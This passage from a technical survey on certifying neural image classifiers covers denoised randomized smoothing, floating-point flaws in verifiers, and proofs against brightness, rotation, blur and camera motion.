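On the whole CIFAR-10 test set, with 100,000 noisy copies of each image, a classifier fine-tuned on denoised images reached 65.5% at radius 0.5 (σ = 0.25) and 35.5% at radius 1.0 (σ = 0.5). Its pretraining on a much larger collection of photographs mattered little, since a smaller classifier trained only on CIFAR-10 reached 63.8% and 36.4% after the same fine-tuning.

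These pipelines are slow. The CIFAR-10 version processes 825 copies a second, so each certificate takes about two minutes. For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues report 1.5 seconds per image in batches of 32. Read literally, that means 10,000 copies take over four hours, but if the figure is for a whole batch, they take about eight minutes.

### Where denoising goes wrong

Diffusion models normally remove noise in many steps, adding a little fresh noise after each. Carlini and colleagues found that classification was worse with this process than with a single denoising step. At σ = 1.0, a single step gave blurry but mostly faithful images, while the full process gave sharp images that sometimes showed a different object. Each addition of fresh noise destroys some of the remaining information about the original image, and the model replaces it with invented details.

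A sampler that adds no fresh noise avoided much of this. At σ = 1.0, it raised one CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8%. But it used 35 passes through the diffusion model per copy instead of one, and a certificate needs thousands of copies.

Single-step images cause a milder problem, because a classifier trained on sharp photographs has never met them. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, write the denoised image as

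*denoised image = clean image + σ · (true noise − estimated noise).*

The classifier therefore receives any error in the estimated noise, multiplied by σ. Fine-tuning on denoised images helps with typical errors. Hedayatnia and colleagues also wanted the classifier to handle the worst errors, so they adjusted the noise in each training image by one gradient step to make the denoised result as misleading as possible. This is adversarial training against the denoiser's errors, and it does not change the certificate's proof.

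They certified with 10,000 copies at α = 0.001. On ImageNet at radius 1.0 (σ = 0.5), certified accuracy was 54% with an unchanged classifier, 59% after ordinary fine-tuning and 64% after their training. At radius 3.0 (σ = 1.0), the figures were 13%, 22% and 29%. The test used only 100 images, so each percentage point is one image, and the five-point gain at radius 1.0 is weak evidence by itself.

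Their CIFAR-10 test had 500 images. At radius 1.0 (σ = 0.5), the same three classifiers reached 23.0%, 42.8% and 46.6%, and here most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning.

### Choosing the noise for each image

A small σ limits the certified radius, while a large one destroys detail and lowers accuracy at small radii. The best σ varies from image to image, but computing the radius at several noise levels and keeping the largest doesn't give a valid certificate. The altered image might get a different σ, and therefore a different smoothed classifier that the certificate doesn't cover.

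Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) fix this in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* by also certifying the choice of σ. A second smoothed network picks σ, and its certificate guarantees that it picks the same σ for every input within some radius of the image. The final radius is the smaller of this radius and the one certified for the label. If the choice of σ is certified to 0.8 and the label to 1.2, the image's certified radius is 0.8. Each certificate uses half of the permitted error rate. Certification with 10,000 noisy copies took an average of 22.58 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 14.07 seconds for ordinary smoothing.

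Their headline gains of 15% to 20% on CIFAR-10 are relative, and the comparison is with another adaptive method. At radius 0.5, certified accuracy rose from 39.15% to 45.27% with noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 to choose from. An unmodified classifier with σ fixed at 0.25 reached 57.02% at that radius. The ImageNet results, with 10,000 copies and α = 0.001, show the same trade:

| ℓ2 radius | σ fixed at 0.5 | σ fixed at 1.0 | σ of 0.5 or 1.0, chosen per image |
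|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.4% | 56.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.5 | 64.4% | 47.8% | 60.6% |
| 1.0 | 52.4% | 37.4% | 48.0% |
| 1.5 | 34.8% | 29.4% | 33.6% |
| 2.0 | 0.0% | 24.0% | 17.0% |

The adaptive classifier is not the best in any row of the table, even though its developers fine-tuned it and used the fixed-σ classifiers off the shelf. Its advantage is that one system gives useful certificates at every radius listed. A developer whose specification has a single radius would do better with a fixed σ chosen for that radius.

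### Spreading the noise over several steps

Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, found a way to certify denoising in many steps. Their process starts from pure noise and nudges the emerging picture towards the input at each step, so it consults the input repeatedly through fresh noise. The accounting comes from differential privacy, a theory that limits how much a random output can reveal about a small change in its input. Several noisy looks at an image are equivalent to one look with noise σ, where

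*1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + …*

For instance, four looks at the input with noise 2.0 reveal as much as one look with noise 1.0. The process stops looking at the input once it has used up this budget, and the usual radius formula then holds for the whole chain.

Shpilevskiy and colleagues compared their method with single-step denoising on 250 ImageNet images. They measured certified accuracy at radius zero, which only requires that the correct label certifiably wins the vote. Their best version scored slightly lower at σ = 1.0 (60.4% against 62.0%) but higher at σ = 1.5 (46.8% against 38.4%) and σ = 2.0 (32.0% against 26.8%). The method takes 20 denoising steps per copy, so on current evidence the extra computation is worthwhile only at noise levels where most images already fail.

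### Small changes to every pixel

Gaussian smoothing certifies an ℓ2 ball, but many specifications limit the change to each pixel value separately. An ℓ∞ ball of radius ε in d dimensions has corners at an ℓ2 distance of ε√d, so an ℓ2 certificate of R covers an ℓ∞ radius of only

*R/√d.*

Cohen and colleagues proved that, given only p, Gaussian smoothing can certify every change within the ℓ2 ball and no change outside it. They suspected that other noise distributions would suit other norms.

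For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072, so an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 needs an ℓ2 radius of 0.43. The fine-tuned classifier of Carlini and colleagues certified 79.3% of images at 0.25 and 65.5% at 0.5, so its figure at 0.43 is between those two, probably near 69%. That would exceed both the 66.04% from certified training and the 67.49% that Zhang and Sun proposed as an upper bound, although smoothing's certificates have a small error rate.

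On CIFAR-10, a certified ℓ2 radius must be at least 1.74 to cover every ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 8/255. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 32.0% of 500 CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.75, using noise with σ = 1.0 and 10,000 noisy copies of each image, which is not far below the 35.5% from certified training.

Larger images need more noise for the same guarantee. For a 224 by 224 colour image, √d is 388, so certifying 8/255 requires R = 12.2. With 100,000 copies, σ must then be at least 3.2, which is more than three times the full range from black to white.

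Cohen and colleagues answer this in part by arguing that larger images tolerate more noise. Shrinking a 224 by 224 image to 56 by 56 averages blocks of 16 pixels, which cuts the noise's standard deviation σ to a quarter. If the small image is still recognizable at σ = 0.5, the large one should be recognizable at σ = 2.0. The certified ℓ2 radius could then grow as fast as √d, in which case the ℓ∞ radius would stay the same.

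In practice, the noise destroys too much detail well before 3.2. In the test by Shpilevskiy and colleagues, the clean accuracy of single-step denoising fell from 69.6% at σ = 1.0 to 46.8% at σ = 2.0. A better denoiser can use more of the detail that remains, but it can't recover what the noise has destroyed.

### Networks too large for other proofs

Smoothing needs only the labels that f gives to noisy copies of the input, so the proof holds for any number of layers and any type of neuron, even if f includes steps without a gradient. Salman and colleagues used this property to certify image classifiers that they could reach only through a company's online service. The same idea extends, with different formulas, to random rotations and to networks that output images.

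This is a big advantage over bound propagation, which is already hard to apply to transformers with about 70,000 parameters. The ImageNet pipeline of Carlini and colleagues has about 857 million parameters, and its running time grows only in proportion to the time one pass takes.

Smoothing is no longer the only method that works at this scale. Hu and colleagues built even larger Lipschitz-bounded networks, whose certificates have no error rate and take a single pass to compute. But they had to design those networks for the purpose, and at radius 1 on ImageNet they certified 22.4% of images. Carlini and colleagues certified 54.3% with smoothing, using parts that others had built for ordinary image generation and classification. Their classifier was trained on extra data, so the method may account for only part of the gap.

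## Can a proof of robustness be wrong?

A smoothing certificate has a stated chance of being false. Deterministic proofs sometimes fail too, even though they are supposed to hold without exception. The theorem is usually correct, but the network it describes may differ slightly from the one that runs, or the program that applied it may have a bug.

### The order of a sum

The proofs in the earlier sections treat a network as a function on real numbers. A computer stores each number with a limited number of binary digits and rounds after every operation. In the common 32-bit format, the next whole number it can store after 16,777,216 (2²⁴) is 16,777,218. Consider the sum

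*1 + 1 + 16,777,216 − 16,777,216.*

Working from left to right, the computer gets 2, then 16,777,218, then 2, which is correct. If it starts with the large number instead, adding each 1 gives a result that rounds back to 16,777,216, so the final answer is 0. In the 64-bit format, both orders give 2.

A neuron may add up thousands of terms, and the order in which it adds them depends on the hardware, the software library and even the number of images processed together. Changing the order changes the rounding error, usually by a tiny amount, but someone who controls the weights can make that difference change the network's output. *No Soundness in the Real World* describes digit classifiers with hidden behaviour that only certain rounding patterns trigger. One of them, running on a graphics processor, classified 98.11% of test images correctly when it processed ten at a time and 0.11% when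 it processed them one at a time.

The same paper tested eight well-known verifiers in ten configurations. All ten missed a network that misbehaved only at a different numerical precision from the verifier's own. They also missed one that misbehaved only under a few rare orders of addition. (That network behaved normally in all eight environments the researchers tried, so the failure is less alarming than it sounds, though a proof should still cover those orders.)

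Many verifiers guard against rounding in their own calculations with outward rounding, which rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up so that the interval always contains the exact result. But adding the sum above from left to right needs no rounding, so the interval contains only 2 and excludes the 0 that another order produces. *No Soundness in the Real World* proves that outward rounding covers the deployed result if the verifier adds the terms in the same order as the deployed network, and that it can fail otherwise. Finding the worst order is probably intractable, and sorting the terms by size doesn't reliably find it. A developer could fix the order and precision in deployment, but the proof would then hold only for that setup.

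Two attacks from 2021 exploited related weaknesses. Dániel Zombori and colleagues targeted numerical errors in the verifier's mixed-integer solver. When *No Soundness in the Real World* repeated their attack on eight configurations, the attack succeeded against three, all of which relied on numerical optimization. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard's attack works when the verifier and the deployed network use different precisions.

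### A certifier with a proof of its own

Ordinary bugs can do more damage than rounding. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) report three flaws in a published program that certifies images using Lipschitz bounds. One bug made the computed Lipschitz constants far too small when a network had small weights. To demonstrate it, they rescaled the weights of an ordinary digit classifier while leaving its outputs almost unchanged. The program then reported that 98.42% of the test images were correctly classified and robust at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. But they found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, all of which the program had certified.

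Another bug made the program certify an output at any radius if all classes had the same score, even though the slightest change can break a tie. The last flaw was that rounding turned some very small Lipschitz constants into zero.

The program's method for estimating Lipschitz constants, power iteration, was also unsafe. It repeatedly multiplies a vector by a layer's matrix to find the direction that the matrix stretches most. If it stops early, the measured stretch is below the true maximum, and the certified radius is too large. For a single score of 0.6 and a true constant of 1, the correct radius is 0.6, but an estimate of 0.95 would give 0.63.

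Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with tools that check code against a formal specification. They proved that whenever the program certifies an output, no input within the stated radius gets a different label. Their method approaches each layer's constant from above and calculates with exact fractions, which avoids rounding. This rules out all three flaws. However, they cite an estimate that verifying a program takes about ten times as much work as writing it, and calculating with exact fractions becomes very slow for large networks. The certifier also handles only fully connected ReLU networks.

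Even this proof assumes that the network being certified computes with real numbers. Murray (2026) tested whether that assumption matters in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. Lipschitz bounds are conservative, so they could leave enough slack to absorb rounding errors.

The slack was insufficient in principle. For each of three image classifiers running at 32-bit precision, Murray found 30 false certificates, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At 16-bit precision, which rounds much more coarsely, the radii were between 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³. A separate search, using ordinary test images and the radii at which researchers normally evaluate these networks (0.141 to 0.3), found no false certificates at 32-bit precision.

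Murray then altered the weights so that large internal values cancelled in real arithmetic but left rounding errors when the network ran. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. An attack refuted 24 of those certificates. For the altered CIFAR-10 network, it refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%. These are minimum counts, since a better search might refute more.

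Rounding therefore looks like a small risk for a network that a developer trained honestly, although a search that finds no failures doesn't prove there are none. It is a much bigger risk for someone who downloads weights from a stranger and relies on a certificate to check them.

### Leaving room for rounding

Murray's remedy requires a larger lead over every competing class before certifying an image. If L now bounds how fast that lead can change, the requirement is essentially

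*lead > L · ε + allowance for rounding.*

The allowance must cover rounding at every input in the ball, since an attacker could choose any of them, but calculating it does not require running the network on them all. For a sum of n terms, textbook error analysis limits the rounding error to roughly (n − 1) · u times the sum of the terms' absolute values, where u is 2⁻²⁴ in the 32-bit format. For the four-term sum above, this limit is about 6, while the actual error in the bad order is 2. The limit is loose, but it holds for every order of addition, so a certifier based on such limits can in principle cover every order, whereas outward rounding along a single order covers only that one.

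Murray's certifier rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted and took milliseconds per image. It lost few valid certificates except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the network at higher precision recovered most of the lost ones. By contrast, GPUPoly, another verifier designed to cover floating-point execution, certified almost nothing on four of the five image models at 32-bit precision because its rounding allowances were so large.

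Murray checked the theory with the Rocq proof assistant, but the Python program that issues the certificates is unverified. He used Claude Code and ChatGPT throughout the work, including for the formal proofs. Since Rocq checks every step of the proofs, readers don't have to trust the AI's reasoning, but they do have to trust the definitions, assumptions and theorem statements.

### How often verifiers are wrong

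General-purpose verifiers such as α,β-CROWN combine many algorithms with specialized code for graphics processors, so verifying the whole program would be an enormous job. Competition results give some idea of how often such tools err. The table uses the counts Ladner and colleagues published for the main track in 2026. Each percentage is the tool's number of wrong verdicts divided by its total number of correct and wrong verdicts.

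| Tool | Wrong verdicts | Share | Where most of them occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 79% | Text classifiers (661) |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 3.4% | Text classifiers (86) |
| nnenum | 58 | 4.0% | Text classifiers (54) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 0.9% | Encoded logic problems (14) |
| ACT | 10 | 0.6% | Distribution shift (7) |
| SobolBox | 2 | 0.4% | Image generation (2) |
| CORA | 1 | 0.06% | Encoded logic problems |
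| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 0.03% | Hidden counterexamples |

The competition recorded none for Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, n2v or Bright.

A "wrong verdict" here can be a false proof or a claimed violation without a valid counterexample. A false proof is far more dangerous, because someone may deploy the network because of it. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples. The published totals for NeuralSAT and nnenum don't separate the two kinds of error.

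On the text classifier benchmark, NeuralSAT earned 9,630 points for 963 correct verdicts but lost 12,900 in penalties for 86 wrong ones, so it scored zero.

A clean record does not guarantee that a tool's proofs are correct, because the organizers can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample or they know the answer in advance. SobolBox, for example, searches sampled inputs for extreme outputs and reports "proved" if the range it finds contains no violation. Its developer acknowledges that these verdicts are unsound, yet the tool received credit for 204 proofs and only two penalties. On the image-generation benchmark, it got credit for nine proofs, while the two leading tools each got credit for at most eight.

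Verifiers can also interpret the same specification differently. The file format for specifications used to lack a precise grammar, so each team wrote its own parser, and these parsers accepted slightly different syntax. A tool that misreads a specification can produce a valid proof of the wrong property. A new version of the format, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and comes with parsers in several programming languages.

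### When a counterexample counts

Rounding also makes disagreements between tools harder to settle. Suppose one tool reports a proof and another produces an input that violates the specification by a tiny amount. In earlier years, the organizers accepted counterexamples that met the constraints within a small tolerance. But a property can hold under the exact constraints and fail under the loosened ones, so both results could be correct under those rules.

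In 2026, the organizers stopped allowing any tolerance on a counterexample's input, which must now lie exactly within the permitted set. They rerun the network on that input with a fixed version of standard software. If the output violates the specification exactly, the counterexample is valid and any tool that claimed a proof loses 150 points. If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample gets full points, but the counterexample doesn't invalidate another tool's proof, so both tools can score even though their verdicts contradict each other.

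Rerunning the network can't resolve the closest cases. If the correct class leads by 0.000001 in exact arithmetic and rounding can shift the lead by 0.00001, the computed lead could be positive or negative. Different hardware or software might reverse the result. For a ReLU network, computing with exact fractions would show whether the mathematical network violates the property at that input, but the deployed network could still give the opposite answer. As Ladner and colleagues acknowledge, keeping the software fixed makes the decision reproducible but still dependent on the implementation.

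### Problems with known answers

Testing a verifier on problems built to have known answers can expose false proofs without relying on a rival tool. The SAT ReLU benchmark, the set of 3-SAT networks described earlier, uses 50 formulas that have a solution and 50 that don't. It exposed all 14 of SuperSimple's wrong verdicts and the only one from CORA. Rounding may partly explain these errors, because a valid counterexample must make one of the network's outputs exactly zero, which leaves no margin for rounding error.

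SoundnessBench contains counterexamples hidden where gradient attacks are unlikely to find them. SuperSimple, which uses an ordinary PGD attack, found none in the benchmark's 60 instances, while Vibecheck found 39 and α,β-CROWN found 45. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong verdicts. α,β-CROWN, whose developers had proposed the benchmark, gave one, which was its only error in the main track. Without that error, it would have had the best score on the benchmark.

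Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, generate problems that are hard to verify but have a short mathematical proof of robustness. For example, for any number s and constants b > c,

*ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c) ≥ 0,*

because ReLU never decreases. A verifier that bounds the two terms separately loses this relationship. If s lies between −1 and 1, with b = 0.1 and c = 0, separate intervals allow the difference to be as low as −1. The score of the correct class can be an average of many such differences plus a small positive constant, with every other class at zero. That network is robust everywhere, but the errors in a loose bound can hide it.

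In another of their designs, the first layers map the whole perturbation set to a single point. The outputs of the later layers are then constant across that set, so those layers can be arbitrarily large and complicated without changing the answer.

Troxell and colleagues tested five verifiers and report several problems with numerical tolerances and one implementation bug. But test problems that are known to be robust can expose a verifier that reports a false violation or gives up, not one that declares everything proved. Catching that kind of verifier requires test problems with real counterexamples, such as those in SoundnessBench.

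In another test, the verifier ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the resulting values fall within the bounds it has calculated. Any value outside them reveals a bug. This is a sensible precaution, but it didn't prevent ACT's wrong verdicts, and sampling can easily miss an input where a bound fails.

### Proofs that another program can check

None of these tests can show that a verifier is correct in general. An alternative is to require evidence for each verdict instead of trusting the verifier. When the verdict is a violation, the counterexample is that evidence. For a proof, the verifier would have to record its reasoning in enough detail for a separate program to replay it. Hai Duong, ThanhVu Nguyen and Matthew Dwyer pursue this idea in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*.

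For the two-neuron network used earlier to compare verification methods, the record would list the two cases, x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0, with the calculation y = 0 for each. The checker confirms that the cases cover every input and that the arithmetic is right. For a larger network, the record would contain a tree of cases and, for each final case, the multipliers that combine the network's inequalities into the required bound. Finding good splits and multipliers is hard, but checking them takes only arithmetic. If a bug in the search produces an invalid proof, the checker rejects it.

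The checker can be much simpler than the verifier, so proving its code correct is more realistic. The main drawback is the size of the record, which grows as fast as the verifier's search tree. The checker would also need exact fractions or careful rounding, which takes extra time. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition, so for now participants only have to back up the violations they report.

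Replaying a proof doesn't account for rounding error, because the proof is still about a network that computes in exact real arithmetic. The specification can allow for rounding by requiring the correct class to lead by more than the largest possible rounding error instead of by more than zero.

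## How can blur, lighting and camera motion be verified?

The proofs described so far mostly cover a norm ball around an image, which poorly represents changes such as a brighter scene or a moved camera. The one-pixel shift from the first section is an extreme case. For a 224 by 224 colour photograph with one vertical edge between black and white, the shift changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of about 26 and an ℓ∞ distance of 1, while the smoothing certificates above reached an ℓ2 radius of 3. Enlarging the ball to include the shift doesn't work, because an ℓ2 ball of radius 26 also contains every version of the image with a patch of about 15 by 15 pixels repainted, enough to erase a distant pedestrian, and an ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 contains every possible image.

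The usual approach is to describe the change to the image with a few numbers, such as an angle or a brightness, and let only those numbers vary.

### Brightness is a line

Suppose the light changes every value of an image x by the same amount:

*x′ = x + b, with b between −0.1 and 0.1.*

Adding the same brightness shift b, between −0.1 and 0.1, to every pixel value of an image produces a line segment of possible images. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 contains that segment but also lets each value change separately, so a 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 free variables instead of one. If b moves in whole steps of 1/255, the segment contains 51 images and the ball up to 51³⁰⁷². Running the network on all 51 images is enough to check the segment, without a verifier. A proof becomes useful when b varies continuously or when several such changes combine.

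The line also gives much tighter bounds. If a first-layer neuron has weights wᵢ, its sum can change by up to 0.1 · Σ|wᵢ| over the ball, but only by 0.1 · |Σwᵢ| over the line. For a neuron with 100 inputs, half weighted 0.1 and half −0.1, the maximum change is 1 over the ball and 0 over the line.

Real pixels can't go below black or above white, so the specification should clip them, which takes two ReLU neurons per value:

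*clipped value = ReLU(x + b) − ReLU(x + b − 1).*

Only values within 0.1 of black or white make these neurons unstable. If b is the only parameter, a verifier can also split its range into 100 short pieces and verify each one separately. Each additional parameter multiplies the number of cases, so splitting brightness, contrast and angle into 100 pieces each gives a million cases.

Varying a single parameter can still greatly reduce accuracy. Li, Weber and colleagues report in *TSS* (2021) that random brightness changes within ±40%, chosen without an optimizer, cut an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8%. However, a proof about b covers only uniform brightness changes, not a shadow across half a traffic sign.

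### Blur and rotation

Blur mixes each pixel with its neighbours, and the table of weights for this mixture is called a kernel. If B(x) is the fully blurred image, a one-parameter family of blurs is

*x′ = (1 − t) · x + t · B(x), with t between 0 and 1.*

If a row of pixels has values 0, 0, 1, 1 and continues unchanged on both sides, averaging each pixel with its two neighbours gives 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1. Setting t = ½ gives 0, ⅙, ⅚, 1, halfway between the original and averaged rows. Because the original image is fixed, x′ is exactly linear in t, so a verifier can put the formula in front of the network as a layer whose only input is t.

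However, the family contains only blends of one sharp and one blurred picture. A longer camera shake spreads the kernel over more pixels, and a shake in another direction rotates it, so a realistic specification needs more kernels or more parameters. For simple filters, one can try every kernel size. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) points out that the sizes are whole numbers no larger than the image's width, so a 224 by 224 image has only 223 of them, from 2 by 2 to 224 by 224.

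Rotation is harder. Each pixel of the rotated image takes its value from a point in the original that usually falls between four pixels, p₁ to p₄. Bilinear interpolation averages them according to how far across (s) and how far up (v) the point lies:

*(1 − s)(1 − v)·p₁ + s(1 − v)·p₂ + (1 − s)v·p₃ + sv·p₄.*

Both s and v depend on the sine and cosine of the angle, and the formula multiplies them, so the pixel's value follows a curve as the angle changes. The four neighbouring pixels used in the formula also change. At 100 pixels from the centre, one degree of rotation moves the point 1.75 pixels, which is enough to change the set of neighbours at least once.

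A deterministic verifier can enclose each of these curves between linear functions of the angle and use them in ordinary bound propagation. In 2019, Mislav Balunović and colleagues used a single line for each bound to certify 62.5% of CIFAR-10 images for rotations of up to 10°, but their method did not scale to large ImageNet networks. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) uses bounds made of several linear pieces, which can follow a curve more closely than one line.

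### Adding noise to the angle

Randomized smoothing doesn't require bounds inside the network, and it also works on transformation parameters such as the angle of rotation. One rotates the image by many random angles, instead of adding noise to the pixels, and takes a vote on the label. Fischer, Baader and Vechev proved in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) that the usual radius σ · Φ⁻¹(p) then applies in degrees. If the standard deviation of the angles, σ, is 20° and the share of copies that get the winning label, p, is 93.3%, the label holds for every rotation of less than 30°. The noise has one dimension instead of 150,528, which avoids the √d penalty that made large ℓ∞ certificates impossible.

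The theorem requires the changes to add up, so that turning an image by 10° and then by 20° gives the same result as turning it by 30°. Interpolation breaks this rule because each turn blurs the image a little, and turning it back doesn't restore the original. Fischer and colleagues therefore compute an upper bound E on the ℓ2 distance between the image turned in two steps and the image turned in one. They smooth the classifier with pixel noise so that it tolerates any interpolation error up to E, then smooth the resulting classifier again with random angles.

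This takes a lot of computation. The CIFAR-10 experiments used up to 200 angles with 10,000 noisy copies each, or two million passes through the network per image, which took 96 seconds. The smoothed classifier's certified accuracy was 56%, and the median certified angle was about 25°.

Their main result is 73% certified accuracy for rotations of up to ±30° on a ten-class version of ImageNet. The median certified angle was 30°, the largest they considered, but the 25th percentile was only 12°. If those percentiles describe the correctly classified images, between 37% and 55% of all images had a certificate for the full range. For ImageNet-sized images, they also estimated E from ten random angles per image instead of bounding it over all angles. As they acknowledge, this formally limits the guarantee to random rotations, so it doesn't cover a deliberate attacker.

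Li, Weber and colleagues closed that gap by sampling many angles across the range, bounding how much the image can change between neighbouring samples, and using pixel noise to cover the difference. The method certified only 30.4% of ImageNet images, but the guarantee holds for any rotation within ±30°, including one chosen by an adversary.

*TSS* also classifies changes by whether they are resolvable, meaning that applying a change twice in a row, even by different amounts, is equivalent to applying it once by some other amount. Brightness, contrast and Gaussian blur are resolvable. Translation is resolvable if the empty strip at the edge is filled by mirroring the image, but not if it is filled with black. Neither method reproduces the new scenery a real camera would see there. Compositions need separate checks, since rotation and translation together are often not resolvable even where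 each is resolvable alone.

Gaussian blur shows why the noise should suit the change. Two successive blurs add their variances, and a variance can't be negative, so an attacker can only push in one direction. Li and colleagues found that exponential noise works better here than Gaussian noise. Suppose the random blurs have an average variance m and a share p of the copies get the winning label. An extra blur of variance v can multiply the share of dissenting copies by at most e^(v/m), so the label is safe as long as

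*(1 − p) · e^(v/m) < ½.*

With p = 0.99, the label survives any extra variance of up to 3.9 times m.

Other blurs and pixelation are not resolvable. *GSmooth* (2022) extends smoothing to them, with lower certified accuracy than for changes that add up.

### Moving the camera

Turning or shifting a flat picture treats the scene as a photograph on a wall. When a camera moves, near objects shift more than distant ones and hidden surfaces come into view, so the specification needs a three-dimensional model of the scene. For a point at depth Z and sideways distance X, a camera with focal length f that moves forward by t sees the point at a horizontal distance from the image centre of

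*f · X / (Z − t).*

The MetaRoom dataset supplies such models. It contains simulated rooms with 20 everyday objects, each stored as a dense cloud of coloured points that software can project into a camera at any position. In the 2025 VNN-COMP benchmark based on it, described by Kaulen and colleagues, the images are 32 by 56 pixels, and the camera moves along its viewing direction by up to 0.00001 m or turns by up to 0.00025°. The verifier gets a lower and an upper limit for each pixel over that motion and must prove that the label holds for every combination of pixel values within those limits. Because this lets pixels vary independently, the benchmark loses the main advantage of having a single parameter.

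These radii are tiny. If the focal length is 50 pixels, a picture of this width has a field of view of nearly 60°. Moving the camera by 0.00001 m then shifts a point half a metre to the side, at a depth of 2.8 m, by about 0.00003 of a pixel. Turning it by 0.00025° shifts a point at the centre of the picture by about 0.0002 of a pixel. Some pixels can still change abruptly, because each one takes the colour of the nearest point that lands in it, and a point may sit on the boundary between two pixels.

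Such a proof is almost useless for a robot, because ordinary vibration moves a camera by more than a hundredth of a millimetre, which is about a tenth of the thickness of a sheet of paper. Proofs for 10,000 such intervals, laid end to end, would cover ±0.1 m. At ten seconds per proof, that would take about 28 hours for one image and one direction of motion.

Smoothing reaches the wider range directly. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing*, which introduced MetaRoom, rendered each scene from 1,000 randomly moved cameras and took a vote. They certified the following shares of test images, at 99% confidence for each:

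| Camera motion | Range | Smaller network (ResNet-18) | Larger network (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards and backwards | ±0.1 m | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| Sideways | ±0.05 m | 83.3% | 70.8% |
| Up and down | ±0.05 m | 81.7% | 89.2% |
| Roll | ±7° | 88.3% | 88.3% |
| Pitch | ±2.5° | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| Yaw | ±2.5° | 91.7% | 96.7% |

The ranges for forward motion and yaw are 10,000 times those of the competition benchmark. But the percentages are consistent with a test set of 120 images, so the sampling error on a figure like 81.7% would be about seven points either way. Hu and colleagues also trained separate networks for each kind of motion, so the table doesn't show that one classifier tolerates all six.

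A camera rarely moves along one axis at a time. The theorem covers combined movements around a fixed axis of rotation if the vote includes noise in every direction involved. Each movement is measured in units of its own noise, and the Euclidean length of the combination must stay within a limit. If the limit is one unit, a camera can use about 0.7 of its forward range and 0.7 of its yaw range together, but not all of both. The experiments tested only single axes.

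The certified classifier also needs images from many slightly different positions for each prediction, so a robot would have to shake its camera or carry a dense model of its surroundings. Hu and colleagues tested camera shaking on a robot arm, with ten views per prediction and no certificates. Accuracy at the worst of ten small movements rose by between 0.1 and 3.5 percentage points, depending on the axis. The improvement on real hardware is still uncertain, because with 114 test positions these gains amount to at most four images.

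Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations*, remove the need to shake the camera during prediction. They render the scene in advance from a row of fixed positions and add noise to the pixels instead. The positions are so close together that, for any camera between two neighbours, every pixel matches one neighbour or the other. If the neighbouring images are an ℓ2 distance D apart, the squared distances from the in-between image to each of them therefore add up to D² at most, so the nearer one is no further away than

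*D / √2.*

An ordinary smoothing certificate with a larger radius at every fixed position then covers all the positions in between.

For ±10 mm along the viewing direction, this took 3,500 rendered views, compared with 10,000 for the earlier method. The abstract reports about 80% certified accuracy with 30% of the views, but that 80% is relative to the earlier method. Certified accuracy was 39.2%, against 49.1% for the earlier method, and at ±20 mm it was 30.0% against 47.5%. Both methods used the same base classifiers in this comparison, which may explain why the earlier one did so much worse than in 2022, when its networks were trained on moving cameras.

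A variant needs only the points visible from one position, which a depth camera can measure, but it must assume that no hidden surface suddenly comes forward. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not validate the method on real scenes and that real cameras may form images differently from their projection software.

All of these certificates have a small chance of being false. *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* proposes a deterministic alternative, which projects the point cloud at closely spaced positions and encloses every pixel's value between linear bounds. This method is attractive for safety-critical uses, although the ranges in the competition benchmark show that such proofs still need much improvement.

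### When there is no formula

Some weather has a usable formula. The standard model of uniform fog mixes the colour x of each pixel with the colour A of the fog, depending on the distance d to the object and the density β of the fog:

*x′ = e^(−βd) · x + (1 − e^(−βd)) · A.*

If the distances are known, β is the only free parameter, and a verifier can bound how each pixel's value changes with β, much as it does for rotation. Rain and snow are harder to reduce to one parameter because every drop and flake has its own position, size and brightness. Li and colleagues found that smoothing against simple changes also improved accuracy on the ImageNet-C corruptions, but this test result doesn't certify robustness to snow.

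An alternative is to learn the change from examples, as in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022). One trains a generative network G that takes a clear image x and a short list of numbers z, and returns an altered image. Different values of z might produce light drizzle or heavy rain. The specification for a classifier f and a clear image x₀ of class c is then

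*for every z with ‖z‖ ≤ r, f(G(x₀, z)) = c.*

Since G and f are both networks, a verifier can treat them as a single network with input z. The input has few dimensions, which helps, but the verifier must also bound everything inside the generator. Researchers have used the same approach for aircraft taxiing, with a generator replacing the camera.

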